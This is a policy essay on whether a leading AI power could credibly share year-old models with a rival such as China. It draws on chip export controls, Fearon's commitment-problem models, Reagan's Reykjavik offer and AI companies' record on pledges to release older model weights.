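China's chip programme is much older than the American controls. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (Chan, 2026), a Brookings Institution researcher's statement to Congress, notes that China's two largest chip manufacturers date from the 1990s and 2000, and that the government set out in 2014 to lead every major part of the industry by 2030. China did this while it could still buy most of the American chips it wanted, so access to them did not end its ambition to build its own industry.

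Selling older chips to China probably did keep Chinese chipmakers short of customers. Chan reports that Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023. By 2025 Chinese suppliers had 41 percent, about half of it Huawei's. Critics of the 2022 controls had predicted something like this, and CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* sets out their argument. Chinese designers could not win customers because their chips were worse, and could not improve the chips without customers to pay for development and write software for them. The critics argued that American controls would break that circle by sending Nvidia's revenue to its Chinese competitors.

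Chan thinks two rounds of American restrictions pushed the programme "into high gear". The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. The Biden administration then restricted exports of chips and chipmaking tools in 2022 and 2023. Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term.

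The rise in market share fits that account but does not prove it. Demand for AI chips was growing rapidly, Beijing was steering buyers towards domestic products, and Nvidia lost some of its share because it was not allowed to sell certain chips.

The spending shows no sign of easing after the H200 permission. Chan's testimony four months later describes plans to make 750,000 of Huawei's newest chips in 2026 and 500,000 from Cambricon, another Chinese designer. Chinese factories aimed to raise output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one to two years. China's latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls.

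Huawei and Cambricon's production plans also help explain the import limits. The two companies hoped to make 1.25 million chips in 2026, while American suppliers had sought permission to ship 3.4 million, most of them probably better than the Chinese chips. Letting in all the American chips could have taken away the customers that Huawei and Cambricon had gained since 2022. The import cap of 200,000 is only about a sixth of the two companies' planned output.

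If Washington had kept the sliding scale after 2022, China would probably have more computing power today and a weaker chip industry, though Beijing might have restricted imports anyway. Allowing the H200 made little difference because so few arrived. Beijing never allowed a steady supply of older chips, so the sales of 2025 and 2026 can't show whether one would weaken a rival's drive to make its own. They do suggest that a government that has been cut off once won't slow its own programme in return for an offer that can be withdrawn.

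### Taiwan's generation rule

Taiwan requires the overseas factories of TSMC, which makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, to use manufacturing processes at least one generation behind the company's best in Taiwan. Officials call this principle N-1. In late 2025, they described a stricter version, N-2, with a gap of two generations.

This lag is long in calendar time. TSMC began mass production of 3-nanometre chips at the end of 2022 and of 2-nanometre chips at the end of 2025, so a generation lasted about three years. (The names no longer correspond to any physical measurement.) Its Arizona factory makes 4-nanometre chips, a refinement of the 5-nanometre generation that started in 2020.

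Like any lag measured in generations, the N-2 rule has the weakness that somebody must decide what counts as a generation. TSMC plans to introduce A16, a process that builds on its 2-nanometre technology, in late 2026, and A14, a more thorough redesign, in 2028. It also plans to make 3-nanometre chips in Arizona from 2027. N-2 would allow this if A16 counts as a new generation. Otherwise, TSMC would have to wait for A14.

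Taiwan's rule is good evidence that a government can administer a generation lag for a private company over many years, although a lag on factories is easier to enforce than one on models because an advanced factory takes years to build and officials can see it. The rule is poor evidence about whether a lag would calm a rival, because the United States, where TSMC is building its most advanced foreign factories, is Taiwan's most important protector. The lag is meant to keep Taiwan indispensable, and many Taiwanese see the concentration of chipmaking on the island as a reason for others to defend it. Even a friendly recipient may object to being kept behind, as American officials have pressed TSMC to move more production to the United States.

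### Where the analogy with models fails

Because chips are scarce, each one sold to China is one fewer for buyers in the United States. The US government can choose how many to allow, and it approved about a quarter of the chips that companies had asked to ship. It can't limit a shared model this way, because the recipient can run the same file on every computer it owns. Chip sales also increase a follower's total computing power, whereas an old model only changes what the follower can do with the computers it already has.

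Chips also wear out. If one in ten failed each year, a buyer that got no replacements would have 59 percent of its chips left after five years. If new chips doubled in speed every two years, the remaining chips would have about a tenth of the computing power of as many new chips as the buyer started with. A seller can therefore weaken a buyer just by ending sales. Model weights become outdated in the same way, but they don't wear out.

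Beijing objected to the H200 largely because it didn't want to depend on a supplier that could stop selling, and in November 2026 the supplier did stop. A government that turned away American chips might still accept American model weights because, as Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* notes, nobody can revoke access to them.

Another difference is that shared models would compete with Chinese model developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, while imported H200s can take sales from Huawei. An American model running on Huawei's chips might even increase demand for them. Beijing has protected its chipmakers because they are years behind and need guaranteed customers. Chinese model developers are only months behind and already give away strong models, so Beijing would have less reason to protect them, and also less reason to want older American models.

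Owning an H200 does little to help China make one, because manufacturing it takes machines that China can't buy and can't yet build well. A seller can therefore supply a rival with chips for years and still keep it behind. But a rival that improves each AI model it receives may need the next one less.

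## Why promises about future models are hard to believe

Even after receiving older models, a follower worries mainly about the models the leader will have in two or three years. Today, the leader can only promise to share those future models.

### A deal that growing power undoes

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why countries fight when war costs both sides and some peaceful settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is a commitment problem. Both countries may prefer the same deal to war, but one of them will later have a reason to break it, and no higher authority can enforce it. This can happen even if neither country is greedy or badly informed.

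Fearon's model of preventive war shows how. Countries A and B divide something worth 1 in each period. A proposes the division, and B accepts it or fights. The winner of a war decides the division for good. A's chance of winning is $p_1$ now and will rise to $p_2$ next period. A payoff one period later counts for only a fraction $\delta$ as much, and war costs B an amount $c_B$. Once A is stronger, it will demand so much that B is barely willing to accept. B foresees this and attacks at once if

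$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c_B(1-\delta)^2.$$

Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 50 to 80 percent, with $\delta = 0.9$ and $c_B = 1$. Once stronger, A will demand 0.9 of the prize in every later period. Even if A gives B all of today's prize, accepting is worth only 1.9 to B, while fighting now is worth 4. Both countries would prefer a permanent even split, worth 5 to each, to war, but A can't bind itself to keep that split after it grows stronger. B therefore attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear invasion.

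The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to AI and considers commitment problems an especially serious danger as one state approaches superintelligence.

Fearon also describes a solution similar to lagged sharing. If countries can "reliably" transfer the sources of military power, a rising country may want to give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack. European powers did something similar through "compensation", in which a country that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. Sharing old models would be a form of compensation, so it would work only if the follower could rely on receiving them.

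The leader also faces a commitment problem, because the follower can't credibly promise to stay content with what it receives. Fearon notes that Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands in 1939 largely because the Finns believed he would use them to press for more. A war followed that both sides had wanted to avoid. In Fearon's analysis, this problem can cause a war only if the smallest possible transfer changes a country's military chances abruptly. That is an argument for sharing models in many small deliveries rather than a few large ones.

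### When the leader would stop sharing

Let $g_n$ be what the leader gains by keeping generation $n$ to itself, and $v_n$ the value of the cooperation it would lose by doing so, such as the follower's restraint or a lower risk of sabotage. The leader keeps sharing only while

$$v_n \ge g_n.$$

More powerful models raise $g_n$, because exclusive use of a model that can run a research laboratory is worth far more than exclusive use of a chatbot. They may also lower $v_n$, since a leader that is far enough ahead has less to fear from an angry rival. Countries ordinarily keep bargains partly because they will need each other's cooperation again. Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers, who would each like to shoot the other in the back, to explain why this incentive fails when the loser may be eliminated. However long they expect to live side by side, the one who is killed can't retaliate.

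If both sides can see which generation will break the condition, the problem also affects earlier ones. The following example uses three generations and invented numbers. In each stage, the follower decides whether to hold back its own AI programme, then the leader decides whether to deliver that stage's model. The follower holds back only if it expects delivery. One stage of restraint is worth 8 to the leader.

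| Generation | Leader's gain from withholding | Restraint that delivery buys if the follower trusts the leader | Restraint that delivery buys if both foresee the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 20 | 8 | 8 at most |

The leader will withhold the third model, because 20 is more than 8. The follower knows this, so it will race in the third stage. The leader then has no reason to deliver the second model, so it keeps that one too and gains 5. The follower expects this as well and races in the second stage, which removes the leader's reason to deliver the first model. The leader therefore shares no models, although it would gladly have shared two of the three.

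This leaves the leader with $2 + 5 + 20 = 27$, all from withholding. If it could have bound itself to deliver the first two models, it would have received two stages of restraint and then the gain from withholding the third, for a total of $8 + 8 + 20 = 36$.

The unravelling would stop if the follower gave the leader something worth 8 on receiving each model, because the leader would then share the first two models even if it ignored the future. Restraint is hard to hand over at the moment of delivery, because it consists of things the follower doesn't do over many months.

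An uncertain end date also helps. Suppose neither side knows which model will be the decisive one, and every new model has the same chance $q$ of being it. The follower gains 4 from a stage in which it holds back and receives the model. It loses 12 if it holds back and the leader keeps the model. Leaving later stages aside, holding back is worthwhile if

$$4(1-q) \ge 12q,$$

which means that $q$ is at most 25 percent. The leader then delivers every ordinary model, since the next stage of restraint is worth more than the 2 or 5 it could gain by withholding.

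This works only while the date is uncertain. If both sides expect $q$ to pass 25 percent in a particular year, the follower will stop holding back that year, so the leader loses nothing by withholding the last model before then, and the unravelling begins there. A forecast that both governments believed, such as the AI Futures Project's expectation of superhuman AI researchers in 2027, could have that effect.

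The lag makes a promise to share easier to believe in one way and harder in another. A leader that has to share a model only after a year gives up less by sharing it, so it has less reason to cheat. But by then it has used the model for a year, and if the model gave it a decisive advantage, it may no longer need the follower's restraint.

### New governments, private owners and hidden models

The unravelling example assumes that the leader's aims never change. Patell and Guest call the possibility that they will the "type shift" problem. Suppose an American government honestly means not to abuse a decisive lead, and its rival is convinced of this. There is still a probability $p$ that the government will have become aggressive by the time it has that lead, because new people are in office or because power has changed the old ones. If the rival would lose $V_B$ from being dominated and $c$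 from starting a war now, it refrains from attacking only if

$$p \le \frac{c}{V_B}.$$

A rival for whom war would be a tenth as bad as domination will tolerate a 10 percent chance of such a change.

An American election could leave a different president to keep the promise. Under a 12-month lag, any model deployed after January 2028 would be due for sharing under the next president. Chinese officials have also seen Washington halt sales of the H20 chip to China and allow them again three months later, under the same president.

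*AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, by Friedman, makes a related objection to the AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the United States and China. Monitoring can detect violations, but it doesn't give a country a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. Friedman notes that the plan's own analysis gives roughly a 48 percent chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. At a constant rate, that is about 6 percent a year, so a follower that applied the same risk to model sharing would value a delivery five years away at about 72 percent of a certain one. A constant rate overstates the value of later deliveries, because the leader's temptation to stop sharing grows with each model.

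Private ownership is another reason for doubt, because either the company or the government could block a transfer. Friedman points out that Congress controls legislation and spending, courts decide property claims, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent, so a president could promise Beijing a model that the government has no clear power to hand over. Companies have also broken pledges to publish older models.

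Private ownership also wouldn't make the leader look less threatening. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts, reacting to Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. The follower may therefore hold the US government responsible for everything American companies build, while doubting that it can make them share it.

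The leader may also have models that the follower can't see. Patell and Guest say a rival would need to know both that the AI systems it has been told about are as described and that there are no others. They think ruling out hidden systems might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the United States, to make sure no secret datacentre could train one.

Secrecy gives the leader less reason to be honest, because the follower can't punish a breach it doesn't notice. In the three-generation example, openly withholding the second model would gain the leader 5 but lose it 8 in restraint from the follower. If the follower has only a probability $d$ of discovering the model, the expected loss falls to $8d$, and the leader gains by hiding the model whenever $d$ is below about 63 percent. The follower may also suspect a breach when none has happened.

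### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

Ronald Reagan's offer to the Soviet Union is the best historical case of a leading country offering to share a future technology with its rival. His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which began in 1983, was a research programme for defences against nuclear missiles, partly in space. Soviet leaders feared that a country behind such a shield could strike first and survive the retaliation. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on American planning before the 1986 summit quotes Reagan's view that the Soviets "genuinely believe that we seek a first-strike advantage", and includes his request for an initiative to counter that fear.

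Part of Reagan's answer was to offer to share the shield. He had made the offer before, and according to the Nuclear Museum, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, did not find it credible. Reagan repeated it when they met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. American note-takers paraphrased the talks, so the wording is only roughly the leaders' own.

On the first morning, Gorbachev proposed halving strategic nuclear weapons. In return, he wanted both countries to promise to stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, for at least ten years, and to keep research on space weapons inside laboratories. According to the White House's *Reagan-Gorbachev Meetings in Reykjavik* (1986), Reagan instead proposed immediately signing a new treaty, which he said "would bind our successors". Under the treaty, either country would invite the other's representatives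 to watch any tests of defences beyond the ABM limits. If a system worked, its owner would have to share it, and the two sides would have two years to negotiate the sharing and the elimination of ballistic missiles.

This was a fairly complete offer, with observers, a trigger, a timetable and an answer to the worry about future presidents. Gorbachev replied at the end of the afternoon session that he couldn't take the idea of sharing seriously, according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). He said the United States would not give the Soviets oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or even milk factories. Sharing its high technology would be "a second American Revolution", he said, and it wouldn't happen. Reagan answered that he would give up the project himself if he thought the benefits would not go to others. Gorbachev said he did not think the president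 knew what the project contained.

Gorbachev judged the promise by how Washington already treated less valuable technology. Reagan might have been sincere, but the officials who refused to export milk factories would presumably have had a say about space weapons too. A Chinese official could likewise judge a promise to share AI models by the recent history of chip exports.

The next morning, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Reagan argued instead that the United States would share out of self-interest, since a technology everyone had would threaten no one. Gorbachev wanted to be certain that neither side could act behind the other's back while both gave up their missiles.

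Reagan had a similar grievance. He recalled that the two countries had stopped nuclear tests for three years in the late 1950s, until the Soviets resumed with a series of unprecedented size. American experts later concluded that the Soviets had been preparing for it throughout the pause, and President Kennedy vowed that the United States would never be caught unprepared again. An AI follower that slowed its own programme in return for old models would have to worry about being caught unprepared in the same way.

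By the final session, Reagan and Gorbachev had come close to a deal. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) for that afternoon shows them discussing the elimination of all nuclear weapons. Reagan accepted ten years without deploying defences and again offered the Soviets the technology. Gorbachev still insisted on confining research and testing to laboratories. Reagan refused, because he had promised Americans that he would not give up SDI, and asked Gorbachev to yield as a personal favour. Gorbachev replied that people would call him a fool if he went home having allowed tests outside the laboratory, and the talks ended without a deal.

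After the summit, Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, complained to colleagues that the United States had offered ten years of non-deployment "plus sharing" and been "scorned" (State Department, *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*). But Gorbachev seems to have given the promise to share almost no weight. He held out for a limit that would take effect immediately and that he could hope to check. The National Security Archive (2006) concluded from the American and Soviet records that a deal would have needed "an exceptional level of trust" that neither side had yet developed.

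The United States never built the shield Reagan had in mind, so nobody learned whether it would have kept its word. It left the ABM Treaty in 2002, under a different president, after giving the six months' notice the treaty required.

The comparison has limits because Reagan was offering a technology that didn't exist, so Gorbachev had no earlier delivery to judge him by. An AI leader could hand over its first old model within weeks of signing.

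### Which kinds of restraint rivals believe

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use overwhelming AI power to destroy their sovereignty. They study promises not to abuse a lead, while lagged sharing is meant to limit the lead. But both depend on what a government will do after it has become much stronger, and the paper's main results also apply to lagged sharing.

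Surprisingly, a leader proves very little by making a large sacrifice up front. Suppose the leader would lose 15 in a war, and domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader. A well-meaning leader would sacrifice up to 15 for a gesture that prevented the war. An aggressive one would sacrifice up to 115, because the gesture would also give it time to become dominant, so it would copy any gesture that a well-meaning leader was willing to make.

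The table lists the kinds of commitment that Patell and Guest compare. The equivalents in a sharing offer are an application of their categories.

| Kind of commitment | Equivalent in a sharing offer | How far a rival could believe it |
|---|---|---|
| A public pledge that is embarrassing to break | Announcing the schedule | Only if breaking it would cost the leader more than domination is worth |
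| A cost paid now, whatever happens later | Handing over the first old models | Little, since an aggressive leader would pay it too |
| A continuing cost, whatever happens later | Paying for inspectors or a joint office | Little, for the same reason |
| A cost the leader recovers by behaving well | Leaving valuable assets with a third party | More, if the assets are valuable enough |
| Removing the option altogether | Being unable to use a new model before sharing an older one | Completely, if it worked and rivals could check it |

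Public pledges are hard to believe because the people who would have to punish a broken one may not want to. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would turn on a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Other governments normally punish cheating by refusing to cooperate later, but a country with a decisive advantage might no longer need their cooperation. Recoverable costs avoid both problems, but a sum that looks enormous today could be trivial to an economy transformed by powerful AI. Removing the option to break the promise would reassure a rival most, but nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

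Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several weaker measures. These include regular diplomacy, appointing officials with a record of restraint, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that developers train their models to follow, and giving Congress more say over first strikes. Regular talks give the rival fresh evidence about whether the leader's aims have changed. But some of these measures could backfire, since a government that suddenly writes rules for AI weapons may seem to know that such weapons are close.

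### What the follower can still count on

A record of past deliveries helps answer Gorbachev's objection only to the extent that an unreliable leader would have behaved differently. In the three-generation example, a leader that plans to withhold the third model has good reason to deliver the first two if the follower trusts it. A follower that began 75 percent confident in the leader would therefore still be 75 percent confident after two deliveries.

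With the same gains and losses as before, the follower will hold back even in the third stage if it is at least 75 percent confident that the leader will deliver the decisive model, however tempting it is to withhold it. An unreliable leader then shares the first two models to protect its reputation, since it would gain 5 and lose 8 by withholding the second. Sharing can therefore last for years without a solution to the commitment problem, but a follower with that much confidence still runs up to a one in four risk of being cheated at the end.

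Patell and Guest also stress that the follower doesn't need certainty. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader is on course for one, or that the leader would abuse it. Suppose it puts the probabilities of these three things at 40, 50 and 25 percent, each assuming the ones before. The chance of domination is then 5 percent, below the 10 percent that the follower in the earlier example would tolerate. As AI improves, the first two figures might rise to 90 and 80 percent, raising the chance to 18 percent. If regular deliveries halved the follower's estimate that the leader was on course for a decisive advantage, to 40 percent, the chance would fall to 9 percent. The reassurance would also only need to last until the situation changed, for example because the follower caught up.

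The strongest reply is that the follower keeps whatever it has received, whereas Gorbachev would have had nothing. Friedman recommends that agreements between the United States and China begin with narrow obligations and reversible concessions, but a delivery of weights reassures the follower because it can't be undone. If a leader stopped sharing, a follower that had just received a 12-month-old model and worked at half the leader's speed would be 18 months behind a year later.

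The harm from a broken promise depends mostly on what the follower gave up for it. A follower that kept its laboratories running and treated the deliveries as a bonus would lose only the later models. One that had closed its frontier projects, let its engineers leave and moved its industries onto the leader's models might need years to recover. The leader can therefore make a credible offer quite easily if it asks for nothing in return, but a sensible follower would be slowest to agree to the restraint the leader wants most.

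## What AI companies have promised about older models, and what they released

AI companies would have to supply the old models, so their past releases could help a follower decide how far to trust an offer. Several companies have promised to publish a model's weights, usually in a social media post or at a product launch. The table lists the main pledges, along with OpenAI's older models, for which it made no pledge. Delays are counted from each model's launch.

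| Company | Model and launch | Pledge | What the company published | Delay | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2, February 2019 | None | Smaller versions first, the full model in November 2019 | 9 months | MIT |
| OpenAI | GPT-3 (2020), GPT-4 (2023) | None | Nothing | | |
| xAI | Grok-1, November 2023 | March 2024: within a week | Base model, March 2024 | 4.5 months | Apache 2.0 |
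| xAI | Grok-1.5, March 2024 | Autumn 2024: each model once the next is finished | Nothing | | |
| xAI | Grok 2, August 2024 | February 2025: in the coming months | Weights, August 2025 | 12 months | xAI's own, restrictive |
| xAI | Grok 3, February 2025 | August 2025: in about six months | Nothing by late September 2026 | Over 19 months | |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss, August 2025 | March 2025: an open model in the coming months | New models, weights at launch | None | Apache 2.0 |
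| Moonshot | Kimi K3, July 2026 | July 2026: by 27 July | Weights, 27 July 2026 | 10 days | Moonshot's own, limits large hosting firms |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2, August 2026 | August 2026: in the coming weeks | The smaller Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Disputed | Apache 2.0 for Glimmer |

MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard licences that let anyone use, change and resell the files with few conditions.

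### xAI and the Grok models

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023 and SpaceX bought in February 2026, has come closer than any other company to a fixed-lag rule. It began well. On 11 March 2024 Musk wrote that xAI would open Grok within a week, and the weights appeared six days later. The software developer Simon Willison noted that the download was 318 gigabytes and probably needed about 320 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. Grok-1 was not yet an old model, since Grok-1.5 came out 11 days later. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*, xAI published the raw base model without the further training that had turned it into a chatbot, so people who downloaded it got less than xAI's customers had.

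That autumn Musk described a general plan to open each model after finishing the next one, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source* recounts. It set xAI apart from OpenAI, which keeps its flagships private. The plan amounts to a one-generation lag, and xAI's launch dates show how it went:

- Grok-1.5 was already due when Musk described the plan, because Grok 2 had launched in August 2024. xAI never published it.
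- Grok 2 fell due when Grok 3 launched in February 2025. Musk said then that it would follow in the coming months, and xAI published it in late August. By that time Grok 4 was out too, so Grok 2 was two generations old.
- Grok 3 fell due when Grok 4 launched in July 2025.
- Nobody can say when Grok 4 falls due. xAI released Grok 4.1 four months after it and has since reached Grok 4.7, but there is no Grok 5. The company could argue that Grok 4 has had several successors or none.

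Even the name of the published model is unclear. Musk called it Grok 2.5, while xAI's own download page calls it Grok 2.

The Grok 2 release was also less open than the first. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reports that research and non-commercial use are free, that commercial users must follow xAI's guidelines, and that nobody may use Grok 2 to develop other large models. The licence version xAI (2025) issued that November is revocable. It ends if a user breaks the terms or sues anyone for copyright or patent infringement over the model, and the user must then delete every copy. It also limits xAI's liability to $100. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) found no training code, no paper and no description of the training data. The ban on developing other models rules out the use a follower would value most, though a rival government would probably ignore the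 ban.

Few people wanted Grok 2 by then. A year after the release, xAI's *Grok 2* download page showed 7,813 downloads in a month, and none of the hosting companies that work with the download site offered the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which came out the same month as the Grok 2 weights, has had more than three million downloads in a month. It is also much easier to run, since Grok 2 takes up 500 gigabytes and needs eight graphics processors, and its licence is more permissive. Still, the figures fit the earlier finding that a 12-month-old model adds little when people can already download better ones.

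When Musk announced the release of the Grok 2 weights, he said Grok 3 would follow "in about 6 months", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. Grok 3 had launched in February 2025, so he was promising a lag of about 12 months. When asked on X in early February 2026 whether xAI would still open Grok 3, Musk answered "Yes" but gave no new date, according to TechBriefly.

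On 15 May 2026 xAI withdrew Grok 3 from its service for developers, as its *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* had announced, and sent any remaining requests to Grok 4.3. LLM Reference's directory entry *Grok 3* still lists the weights as "Not released". The entry recommends Grok 4.7 as the replacement, and that model came out on 21 September, so xAI was by then at least seven months late in releasing them.

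xAI can open things quickly when it wants to. In July 2026 users discovered that Grok Build, its programming tool, could upload their entire folders to the company's servers, including passwords. Willison reports that by the following day xAI had published all 844,530 lines of the tool's code under Apache 2.0, presumably to win back trust.

xAI seems to have faced very few consequences for missing the Grok 3 date. Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* describes a complaint thread on Reddit. Some of the press misread the pledge from the start. Alomar's *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk* took it to mean that Grok 3 would launch in six months, although people had been using it since February. TechBriefly wrote that Musk's "Yes" fulfilled the pledge, although he had only repeated it.

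In November 2026 Musk wrote on X, "We aren't serving open source models." He was responding to a CNBC story about the Chinese models in SpaceX's Cursor, not talking about Grok, so the remark doesn't withdraw his pledge on Grok 3. Goodtech nevertheless contrasts it with his repeated promises of openness. Cursor does offer Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek models, whose weights are open, so the remark is true only if "open source" requires more than open weights.

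### OpenAI's staged release and its separate open models

OpenAI made the first well-known delayed release. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several convincing paragraphs. It feared people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so it published only a version less than a tenth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November.

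OpenAI's nine-month delay was an adaptation period, meant to give others time to study the risks rather than to affect any rival's position. In November the company reported no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that the delay worked or that the danger had always been small. In August, before the full release, two recent Brown University graduates had used public research to train and publish their own copy of the full-size model. The unaided lag was therefore six months and the leader's lag was nine, so OpenAI's final release gave the public little that it didn't already have.

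OpenAI has not released the weights of a flagship model since GPT-2. It sold access to GPT-3 from 2020 through its own servers and licensed the model itself only to Microsoft. TechRadar noted in 2025 that GPT-4's weights were still not public, although OpenAI was selling newer models by then.

When OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025, after postponing the release twice, it published two new models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Deccan Chronicle reports that it trained them only on text, mostly about science, mathematics and programming. If a sharing agreement required only "an open model", a leader could likewise build a new model for its rival instead of handing over last year's best one. The leader could make that model as weak as it liked, so the follower would lose the guarantee it wanted. An agreement to share "the model you sold last December" would cover a particular file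 whose abilities customers had already tested.

### Companies that open their newest models

Meta's release of its first Llama model in February 2023 was a kind of targeted transfer. Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers, under a licence that forbade commercial use. Within about a week, somebody had posted them on a public forum. This is one case, and a company sending files to academics takes fewer precautions than a government would, but it shows how quickly a restricted release can become public.

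Meta released later versions of Llama openly until April 2025. That July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signalled that the company would not open all of its most advanced models (Bellan, 2025, *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*). A spokesperson told reporters that Meta would keep releasing leading open models and would train "a mix of open and closed models" (Inside Telecom, *Meta’s AI Ambitions Collide the Open-Source Dream*).

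Meta's next flagship, Muse Spark, was closed when it appeared in 2026. On 10 August Meta published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters. *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026) reports that Meta also committed to publishing the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* says the promise covers "a version" of Muse Spark within weeks. But Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026) reports that Muse Spark will stay closed and that Glimmer is its nearly identical open version. Journalists who covered the announcement on the same day disagree about which model Meta promised, so Meta has plenty of room to decide later what it meant. Patience adds that a new independent board structure will govern Meta's releases, so any pledge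 may depend on its approval.

By September, such gaps between pledge and release were common enough that Mozilla's ranking of the ten leading models marked each as open, closed, or "Weights promised, not shipped".

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, records that it released them, a 1.56-terabyte download, on that day. He also notes that the licence had become stricter. For K2 in July 2025, Moonshot required only that very large commercial users display the model's name. K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Like Moonshot, xAI tightened its terms as its models became more valuable, moving from Apache 2.0 for Grok-1 to a restrictive licence for Grok 2 and no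 release of Grok 3.

Other Chinese companies don't publish their best models. Alibaba published most of its Qwen3 family in 2025 but kept the largest model, Qwen3-Max, on its own servers. Neither Alibaba nor Moonshot follows a fixed lag. Both decide model by model, and the models Moonshot opens are its current ones. A fixed lag suits a leading company that wants to keep part of its advantage, but a trailing company gains more from publishing a model while people still want it.

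### Why companies open or keep old models

Publishing a model can bring in customers its developer could not serve. Three days after the K3 launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because it ran out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that open weights let other companies run K3 on their own machines, which spreads it much further than Moonshot could. By the day of the release, seven companies were selling access to K3 through one popular marketplace, most at Moonshot's price.

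Meta's interest is similar. Patience argues that its open models are best understood as a way to reach people on hardware Meta doesn't control. Meta also has a political motive. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg used the August release to criticise American restrictions that he thinks benefit foreign laboratories.

A company gains less from releasing an old model. TechRadar suggests that xAI could win goodwill and free improvements from outside developers, and perhaps some new subscribers, while keeping its best product exclusive.

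Companies have several reasons to keep an old model private. The most obvious is revenue, since a company that retires a model usually wants its users to move to the new one. xAI sold developers access to Grok 3 for 13 months, and when it ended the service it moved them to Grok 4.3 at Grok 4.3's prices. If the weights had been public, customers who preferred the old model could have rented it from another company.

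Rivals may also build on a released model. In August 2025 Analytics India Magazine rated Grok 3 as comparable to Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, so publishing it then would have given competitors a good starting point. xAI has reason to take this risk seriously, since Musk admitted in 2026 that Grok was partly distilled from OpenAI's models. An old model may also share its base with a current one. Cursor built two successive products from the same Kimi weights, and a company that does this with its own base model can't publish the older product without giving away much of the newer one.

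Releasing a model's weights also exposes trade secrets. xAI has not disclosed Grok 3's parameter count or architecture, but anyone with the weights could find out both. The files for Grok 2 already show its 64 layers and mixture-of-experts design.

The last reason is safety and legal exposure. A company can't correct or recall a published model, and a copyright owner could test it privately for as long as they liked to see whether it reproduced their work. According to TechBriefly, when Musk repeated the Grok 3 pledge, 37 state attorneys general were taking action against xAI over content moderation, California was demanding changes to its image generation, and the European Commission had ordered X to preserve documents. The one-word reply on X gave no reason for the delay, so it's only a guess that these legal problems contributed to it.

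These motives change at different speeds. Suppose that publishing a model would bring its developer 10 points of benefit at launch, and that this halves every six months as people lose interest. Publishing would also cost 12 points in lost revenue and secrets, halving every four months, plus a legal cost $f$ that doesn't fade. The net gain from publishing at age $t$ months is

$$10 \cdot 2^{-t/6} - 12 \cdot 2^{-t/4} - f.$$

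With these invented numbers and $f = 0.5$, publishing is worthwhile between about 5 and 22 months after launch. If $f$ is above about 1, it is never worthwhile, because interest in the model fades before the gain can cover the legal cost. Waiting doesn't automatically make a company willing to give a model away, and a new lawsuit during the wait could remove the reason to publish.

### What the companies' record implies for a government

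Three of the seven pledges in the table had a date or a definite period. xAI met its pledge for Grok-1 but missed its pledge for Grok 3, and Moonshot met its pledge for K3. Three cases are far too few to estimate how often companies miss such pledges. If each were an independent draw from the same process, a standard 95 percent interval for the failure rate would run from about 1 to 91 percent.

The other four promises were vaguer. xAI published Grok 2 after six months and OpenAI published gpt-oss after four, which fits "in the coming months" if read generously. It is unclear whether Meta kept its pledge, because what it covered is disputed. Of the seven promises, only Musk's general rule of autumn 2024 applied to models xAI had not yet built, as an offer of lagged sharing would, and xAI did not follow it.

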